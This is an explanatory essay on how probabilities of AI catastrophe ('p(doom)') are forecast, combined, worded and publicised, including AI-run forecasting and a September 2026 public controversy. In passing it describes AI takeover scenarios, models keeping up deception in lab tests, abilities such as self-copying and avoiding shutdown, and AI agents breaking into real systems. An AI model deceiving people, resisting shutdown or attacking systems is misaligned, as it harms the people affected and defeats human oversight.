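In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, a public dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), it runs every week, and each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of four models' answers. The launch announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), compares the first results with the answers human experts gave to a similar question in May and June.

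| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100, about twice the experts' 4.2% and 10%. Harford's October column put the figure for AI by 2050 at less than 5%, so anyone quoting the dashboard should give the date of the forecast as well as its deadline.

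The institute's main argument for taking machine forecasts seriously is that one model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. That record is impressive, but it is unclear whether such skill carries over to catastrophes. Alexander also reports that the AI models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, and that machines, like people, have tended to underestimate AI progress. AIRO requires them to make conditional forecasts and to predict AI progress. When the models assumed unusually fast progress over the next six months, their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, and nobody yet knows how good they are at such adjustments.

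The institute's researchers are developing a test in which AI models forecast games of Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing, replay it many times from that point and count how often each outcome follows. This gives forecasters a large set of alternative histories with known frequencies, which they can never have in the real world. A model that cannot judge the effect of a policy in Freeciv would hardly deserve trust on AI policy, though success in the game would be much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted.

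Some of AIRO meets the standard of mechanical objectivity. The institute takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family, and reports the unweighted median of their estimates. Anyone with the same index and the same four estimates would get the same result. But no written rule specifies how a model should turn web pages into a probability. For 2050 the estimates ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since the median was 6%, the other two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's estimate was therefore at least three percentage points below the others, and there is no rule to check it against to decide whether it was mistaken.

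Much of the discretion has moved to the people who build the models and design the exercise. The institute writes the questions and selects models by general ability rather than forecasting record. At launch, all four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with a large stake in how dangerous people think AI is. There is no evidence that either company has trained its models to give convenient answers, but outsiders would find this hard to detect. The models can also find the institute's published surveys when they search the web, so we can't treat their forecasts as independent of the human ones.

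AI models make it much easier to check how the way a question is asked affects the estimate. The institute needed hundreds of people to find out how much lower the public's estimates are when given as odds rather than percentages. A researcher could put both versions to an AI model thousands of times, with different examples and definitions, and measure how much each choice changes the answer. This would reveal judgements that stay hidden in a survey of busy experts, though it would not show which answer was right.

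People may trust the machines' numbers even if nobody does this work. A July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predicts that an 11% chance of an election victory will sound natural from an AI, though it sounds absurdly precise from a person, and that machines may partly escape suspicion of political bias. Porter would recognise the appeal of a judgement that isn't attributed to any person. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* sets a more demanding standard, which is reasoning good enough to change the minds of people with a lot staked on their position.

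The Astral Codex Ten essay shows how hard it is to check a forecast of catastrophe. Its author asked two commercial AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the forecasters weren't good at this kind of question.

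## What a single probability leaves out

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up on its tournament by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* that the median worried participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic with 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Someone who hears only "25%" doesn't know which event the forecaster had in mind, what she expected people to do about it, how much evidence she had, who would cause the harm, or who would pay to prevent it.

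### The event and its causes

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse without recovery. The organisers defined such a collapse as a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI rules billions of people would not count. One reader of the results gave probabilities similar to the worried group's for extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely.

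The participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The two groups disagreed much more about when things might go wrong than about whether they would. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

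For the thousand-year question, the organisers listed three separate outcomes: extinction that AI causes intentionally, extinction that it causes unintentionally, and extinction through human misuse of AI. These call for different precautions. For example, better control of a company's own systems does little against a terrorist who uses an obedient one. If a forecaster adds the three probabilities together, the total doesn't show which outcome she considers most likely.

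Public statements vary in the same way. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of a takeover does not require deaths. Two months earlier, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) had reported a figure for a different event, the death of all humans. The headline is also ambiguous, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone differs from a 10% chance that it will.

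### What people do about it

Christiano also put the risk of AI takeover at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI labs fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). A steady risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years. Perhaps he expects the danger to grow, or the 10% allows for some precautions that the 50% excludes. Because the two figures have different conditions, they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

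Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, wants people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, his first objection is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a separate probability for each thing people might do. He adds that people who give the same number may have very different models of the world. He also argues that forcing a rough intuition into a number can distort it, and that most people lack the training to state one meaningfully. Finally, he thinks people have come to treat the figure as part of their identity, a bit like an astrological sign.

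Suppose three forecasters all think it equally likely that governments will or won't require licences for the most powerful AI systems.

| Forecaster's view of licensing | Risk without it | Risk with it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| It makes no difference | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| It backfires by helping careless rivals | 10% | 40% | 25% |

All three would answer "25%" to an interviewer, though one should campaign for licensing and another against it.

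Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Readers replied that this question is also incomplete, because it does not specify whose policy is meant or how low the risk must fall for a policy to count as preventing extinction. One reader compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Another reader, who works on preventing AI takeover, defended probabilities but found them most useful when they are conditional on a particular mitigation strategy and particular facts about how AI systems turn out.

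To judge what a policy achieves, a forecaster also needs to know the risk without it. For an asteroid this is fairly simple, because its path doesn't depend on human behaviour until somebody tries to deflect it. Climate scientists can at least calculate the warming that would follow if emissions continued on their present course. The risk without mitigation is harder to define for AI, because people build it and companies already work on making it do what users want, since few customers would pay for a system that didn't. A forecast that includes this work already counts some mitigation, but excluding all of it means imagining products that nobody would sell.

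The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread proposes asking for the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A reader objected that developers will use whatever techniques exist when they build it. The estimate could therefore greatly overstate the risk, and people would still quote it as a forecast of what will happen.

Forecasts can also affect the behaviour they depend on. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates in the 2023 study said one reason was that policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk. If politicians had relaxed in response to the lower estimates, they would have removed part of the reason for them. In *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor complains that an unconditional p(doom) looks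 like a constant of nature, when people could change it dramatically. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

### A die with three unseen faces

The evidence behind an estimate of 25% can be strong or very thin. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. The roll is random, which risk analysts call aleatoric uncertainty. You also don't know what is on the unseen faces. This is epistemic uncertainty, and you could remove it by turning the die over.

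If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. It is 1/3 if the unseen faces resemble the ones you have seen. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. A laboratory test may find that a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people in real use or how society would respond.

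He proposes replacing the single probability with three numbers that add up to one, written [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives a Belief of 1/6, a Plausibility of 4/6 and a probability of 1/3.

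Lohn also imagines a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The triplet for his guilt is [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The last number is ignorance, because if the witness is unreliable, her accusation isn't evidence of either guilt or innocence.

A forecaster who gives a 25% probability could have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] if she knows everything relevant and the rest is chance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if she knows almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Lohn shows that even the two groups in the 2023 study could hold the same Belief.

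| Group | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Worried participants | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 25% |

With these triplets, the groups would find the case for catastrophe equally weak but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. This is a mathematical possibility. Nobody asked the participants for the extra numbers, and Lohn does not claim that these triplets describe them. He expects that the worried group would have a high C, because they argued that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and that the sceptics would have a high N, because they argued that the world usually changes slowly.

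The example also depends heavily on the formula for probability, which leaves out I. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that what we don't know resembles what we do know. Someone could equally well split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which would give a probability of C + I/2. The die would then have a 42% chance of landing on a star. The sceptics' probability would be 25% and the worried group's 50%, so the 250-fold gap would shrink to a factor of two with the same triplets.

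The formula also fails when there is no evidence on one side. For Colonel Mustard it gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0), or certain guilt, although Lohn writes that there is no basis for saying how far above 80% the probability is. He suggests that some people who say "25%" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which the formula would turn into 100%.

### Combining two experts

Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% confident that there will be a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

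Both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Yager's rule, the analyst treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Under Dempster's rule, she discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. If the experts themselves put some weight on "don't know", she counts a pairing of "catastrophe" with "don't know" as catastrophe, and a pairing of "no catastrophe" with "don't know" as no catastrophe.

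She can also discount the experts. If she considers each expert only 30% reliable, she multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance. When two experts have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests combining their estimates by logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging.

| What the analyst assumes about the experts | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
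| The remainder is ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As above, but they share the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

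The highest Belief is more than ten times the lowest, although the two experts' original figures stay the same. The assumption that experts are independent can matter even more. Suppose ten experts each have the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Both rules give a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.8. That may be reasonable if the experts have found ten separate pieces of evidence, but if they have all read the same essay, the analyst has counted it ten times.

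Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, the rule makes it certain. Yager's rule instead assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance, which is much more sensible here.

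### Whether three numbers are better than one

Lohn acknowledges most of these difficulties. He writes that no technique is always best, that some lead to paradoxes, and that the variety of possible results is an important shortcoming. He describes Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, as "attempts to quantify the unknowable". They might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probability, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what she claims. His main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly. He asks only that when policymakers ask how likely a catastrophe is, they also ask how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it.

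The two questions are worth asking even without the mathematics. A minister who learns that an adviser has little evidence on either side might fund research or choose a policy that is easy to reverse. She might not think of either option if she heard only "25%".

The triplet still depends on numbers that the expert has no rule for choosing. We can calculate the ignorance about the die because we know that it has six faces. Lohn suggests asking an expert what fraction of the necessary information she has, but nobody knows how much information an assessment of AI catastrophe would need. The analyst also gains some discretion, since she decides how to interpret the remainder, how reliable the experts are and which method to use.

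Forecasters can also use ordinary probabilities to show how much they expect to learn, by stating how far new evidence would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried person who starts at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Another person at 25% might keep the same estimate whether or not the event happened. Stating the revisions in advance also lets other people check in 2030 whether the event happened and whether she revised her forecast as promised.

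The participants spent eight weeks looking for questions of this kind. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how people weigh theoretical arguments and historical comparisons, and new facts before 2030 would hardly change that.

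### Whether the number hides politics

Three officials could accept the 25% figure and still disagree about where the danger comes from and what to do about it. One blames careless companies and wants to make them pay for damage. Another worries about terrorists and wants to restrict who can use powerful models. The third blames rivalry between states and wants a treaty to slow development. Liability would be expensive for developers, restrictions would inconvenience honest researchers, and a slowdown might delay new medicines for people who are ill now. The percentage does not help anyone decide who is responsible or who should bear these burdens.

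Forecasting can help with some political questions. People can estimate the chance that misuse will cause the harm, or the cost of a rule to small companies, and the institute's expert panel has forecast how many large democracies will become authoritarian. But no forecast can settle how much risk is acceptable or whom it is fair to burden. One participant in the 2023 study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Anyone who agrees can skip much of the argument about percentages and argue about the acceptable limit instead.

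Conditional forecasts can be very misleading when used to compare policies. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of alarming AI incidents in the next few years, and expects the government to restrict AI only if they happen.

| Situation | Chance of restrictions | Risk of catastrophe with them | Risk without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incidents (20%) | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| No such incidents (80%) | 5% | 1% | 2% |

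She thinks restrictions reduce the risk in both situations. But given her beliefs, the correct forecast is about 25% if the government restricts AI and about 3% if it doesn't. Restrictions look harmful in the forecast because they mostly occur in the dangerous situation, just as hospitals would look harmful if you noticed only that many people die in them. It would be better to ask her how the policy changes the risk in each situation. Officials who compare two conditional forecasts without checking for this problem could easily choose the worse policy.

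### Numbers against words

An official who says "a serious risk" instead of "25%" still leaves out the event, the conditions and the costs, and her listeners also can't tell how likely she thinks it is. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), discovered this in 1951, after American intelligence officials agreed on a report that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* he recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was shocked, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

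The board had only appeared to agree. Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to rough percentages, in which "probable" meant about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision and that readers would ignore them anyway. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a companion survey that found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms.

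Fixed vocabularies returned after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq. According to *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021), nearly all the intelligence organisations that then set rules for expressing probability chose lists of words with numerical ranges. This fits Porter's account of discredited experts adopting rules, but these experts kept words where they could have used numbers.

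Readers still misunderstand the words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people, most of whom first saw the NATO list with its ranges. Everyone then read a forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians that gave the probability as a word such as "unlikely", a range such as 10% to 40%, or both. People came closer to the intended probability with the range than with the word alone, and adding the word to the range did not help.

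Recent studies have found similar confusion elsewhere. In a quiz taken by more than 5,000 people and described in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the phrase whose meaning varied most was "realistic possibility", which British officials define as 40% to 50%. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* cites a study in which patients taking statins estimated the chance of a "common" side effect at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% when they were given the equivalent number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that interpretations by 19 AI models varied most for "possible", a word that people also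 interpret in different ways.

Verbal probabilities work especially badly for catastrophes. Experiments reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the consequences are more severe. The lists of probability terms are also too coarse. NATO's term for anything below 10% is "highly unlikely", which covers both the sceptics' 0.1% and a 9% risk that would alarm almost everyone. A 25% chance of catastrophe would be "unlikely". Kent warned that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" would sound much more dismissive than the writer intended.

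Words can also imply advice that nobody has argued for. In experiments with stock-market forecasts, *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that phrases such as "unlikely" conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. Collins and Mandel advise experts to use numbers for forecasts and reasoned arguments for advice. This weakens the complaint that numbers hide political judgments, because "high risk" can imply a policy without anyone having to defend it.

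Mandel and Irwin note that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners prefer numbers, which may be partly because vague forecasts are harder to check. The Victorian actuaries protected their discretion in much the same way. The experiments on wording, however, measure only whether readers understand what a speaker believes, not whether that belief is more than a guess.

Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible", unmodified, for important events whose odds they could not estimate. Their superiors often refused to accept this and asked what the analysts were paid for. Once, when the analysts had to produce tables about weapons that did not yet exist, they added warnings about their assumptions. They also printed a notice in red across the numbers, in case someone separated the tables from the warnings.

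## How the percentages gained public authority

People who worry about AI exchanged percentages with one another for years before the public took much notice. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how this group forms its beliefs. They describe several communities that merged around effective altruism, concern for the very distant future and the study of existential risk. They examine the group's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other within the group.

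Yudkowsky complained that within this group a percentage can become a badge. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that claiming a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause.

Outside checks on the group's research seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's goals compatible with human values. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study was a pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%.

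The group's ideas spread to other institutions along with its members and money. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through a fund linked to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used the fund's grants to buy a term free of teaching, without looking into the ideas behind them. FTX soon went bankrupt and the fund closed, but interest in AI safety kept growing, so Bankman-Fried's money can't fully explain that growth.

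In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed points to philanthropists who pay for journalists' fellowships in major newsrooms. She estimates that people from AI safety have recently made up about a fifth of TIME magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and she thinks readers mistake their views for the field's consensus. Politicians picked up AI safety vocabulary too. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his AI forums, asked participants in turn for their p(doom).

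Ahmed's work helps explain how a small group gained an audience, but it can't show whether the group is right, since people with rich donors and close friendships may still have correct beliefs.

### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He wrote that researchers at the companies could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. The lines journalists quoted from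 him contain reasons but no percentage.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he personally put the risk at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to have one.

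According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Hubinger's support made the warning far more explosive. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

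More warnings followed within days. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board on the Wednesday and wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment. Members of Congress begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI.

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the heads of the largest AI developers called for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. At 10 a.m., Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a long essay warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public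 that year because it had too much safety work to do.

Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed to this immediately and Altman promised OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted common safety standards, limits on the pace of progress and agreements with authoritarian governments, all of which would be much harder to arrange.

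David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He suggested that otherwise the push for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they bind. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

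### What followed from the number

The percentage clearly caused some of the reaction. Ronacher (2026), a software developer, writes in *P(doom)* that Hubinger's figure led him to look the term up on Wikipedia. Within a day, Scribner (2026) explained it to Axios readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, citing estimates as high as the 99.99% given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

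The companies' calls for a slowdown are much harder to trace to Hubinger's post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says his first reason is that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He writes that he had become convinced over the last few months, so by his own account he was changing his mind well before Hubinger posted.

AI agents had also been breaking into real computer systems. Ronacher lists attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code. Harford wonders whether Hubinger's post caused an uproar because it came after an unsettling AI-powered hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Other insiders had expressed the same fears for years without getting such a reaction.

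Politicians had their own reasons to act. Senator Bernie Sanders's push to make the most advanced AI illegal was in the news on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and many Americans already disliked AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

The size of Coxon's audience suggests that a warning can spread widely without a percentage. But Hubinger's reply probably sent many readers back to Coxon's post, so the post's view count doesn't show how far it would have spread on its own. The number most likely made the story easier to repeat, while the hacks, the speed of progress and the coming election gave powerful people reasons to respond. The company heads might well have called for a slowdown without the number.

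### What the figure lost on the way

Hubinger had given a lower limit and a deadline, and had said that the estimate was his own. The first detail lost was that 10% was a lower limit. "More than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%, but Axios treated it as one in ten in its comparison with Boeing.

The deadline changed as well. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) urges readers not to trust the number, but describes the claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. The original claim covered a decade from September 2026, which ends in 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the full decade, more than double the original 10%.

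Other people's estimates changed meaning when they were repeated that same week. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Scribner reported Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", and Shendruk listed it as 10–25% in a table of p(doom) figures, having defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction. Things could go really badly for humanity without anyone dying, so the table may greatly overstate how likely Amodei thinks extinction is.

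Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but it left out his caveats. Scribner notes that when Hinton gave that range to CNN in August, he added that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Trusting the source

Porter's engineers calculated because powerful outsiders would not take their word. Hubinger did not publish a method with his figure, so the public had little to rely on except his word, and a colleague with the same information could have given a very different figure. As Shendruk puts it, "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method."

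The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had recently given a median of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, a figure with a published method. Hubinger's figure was more than five times as high, for a much worse event and with an earlier deadline. Yet to show readers that he was not alone, Axios cited Hinton, Musk and Amodei. Fame and position counted for more than procedure in this episode, the opposite of what we would expect from mechanical objectivity.

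Hubinger's position is a reason to listen to him, because he knows things about Anthropic's models that outsiders don't. People also reasonably give extra weight to a statement that embarrasses the speaker's employer, but this applies only if the statement really was against Anthropic's interests. Readers who saw a blunder could take it as honest, while readers who saw marketing before a share sale had grounds to discount it. They were arguing about the speaker's motives, which a technology of trust is supposed to make irrelevant.

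The percentage may still have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people tend to find a risk more credible when it has a number attached, because probabilities usually come from some grounded method. If so, a personal guess benefits from the trust that actuaries and weather forecasters have earned through their track records. This is consistent with Porter's theory, because a number can only pass as impersonal in a society where many numbers are impersonal. The events of September cannot show how large the effect is, because no comparable audience saw Hubinger's warning without its percentage.

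When distrust grew, the companies offered to let inspectors in, rather than writing a manual for calculating the risk as the Army Corps of Engineers had. Proposals for numerical limits came later. Inspection is an older remedy, closer to the seventeenth-century practice of having gentlemen vouch for experiments, and it depends on who the inspectors are. Ronacher points out that METR, the group Amodei had in mind, has strong ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

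### Warnings without a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

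The sentence contains no probability, deadline or policy. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it, which they could not have done if it had stated a percentage. Still, anyone who agrees that AI belongs with nuclear war has roughly ranked it against other dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the sentence's substance but call it "admirably blunt". They think experts translate vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers then translate the numbers back into vague fears, so everyone might as well skip the numbers.

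*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence. In a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year, only about 40% did. A warning without a number can therefore win wide agreement, at least when famous people sign it. But agreeing that something should be "a global priority" commits a respondent to very little, and the 70% figure doesn't show that voters would accept higher prices or slower medical progress to reduce the risk.

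The Harvard event suggests how easily an audience's probabilities move. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes, and a moderator then questioned him for 35 before the audience joined in. Among the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of control rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

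Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, and listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Still, an hour of argument moved newcomers' estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, which is more than the entire figure that alarmed the country in September.

### What people use the figures for

Harford lists several purposes of predictions. Some predictions serve as small talk, while others attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success applying Newton's physics to the economy, but he heavily advertised his successful forecasts. A prediction can even save the life of the person who makes it. Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer and asked him when he, the astrologer, would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. Other predictions help people make better decisions.

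Only the last purpose requires an accurate number, and even an accurate number may not be enough. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have saved them. Similarly, a government that knew the true p(doom) would still have to find out where the danger lay. Harford doubts that "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin that discussion.

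People can also hold opposite attitudes while giving similar estimates. Lina Khan was optimistic with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this bewildered experts, and that her figure is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% later caused a panic. Perhaps Khan was comparing herself with people who gave 50%, whereas the public in 2026 was comparing the risk with that of flying. Whatever the reason, listeners could not tell from the number how worried to be.

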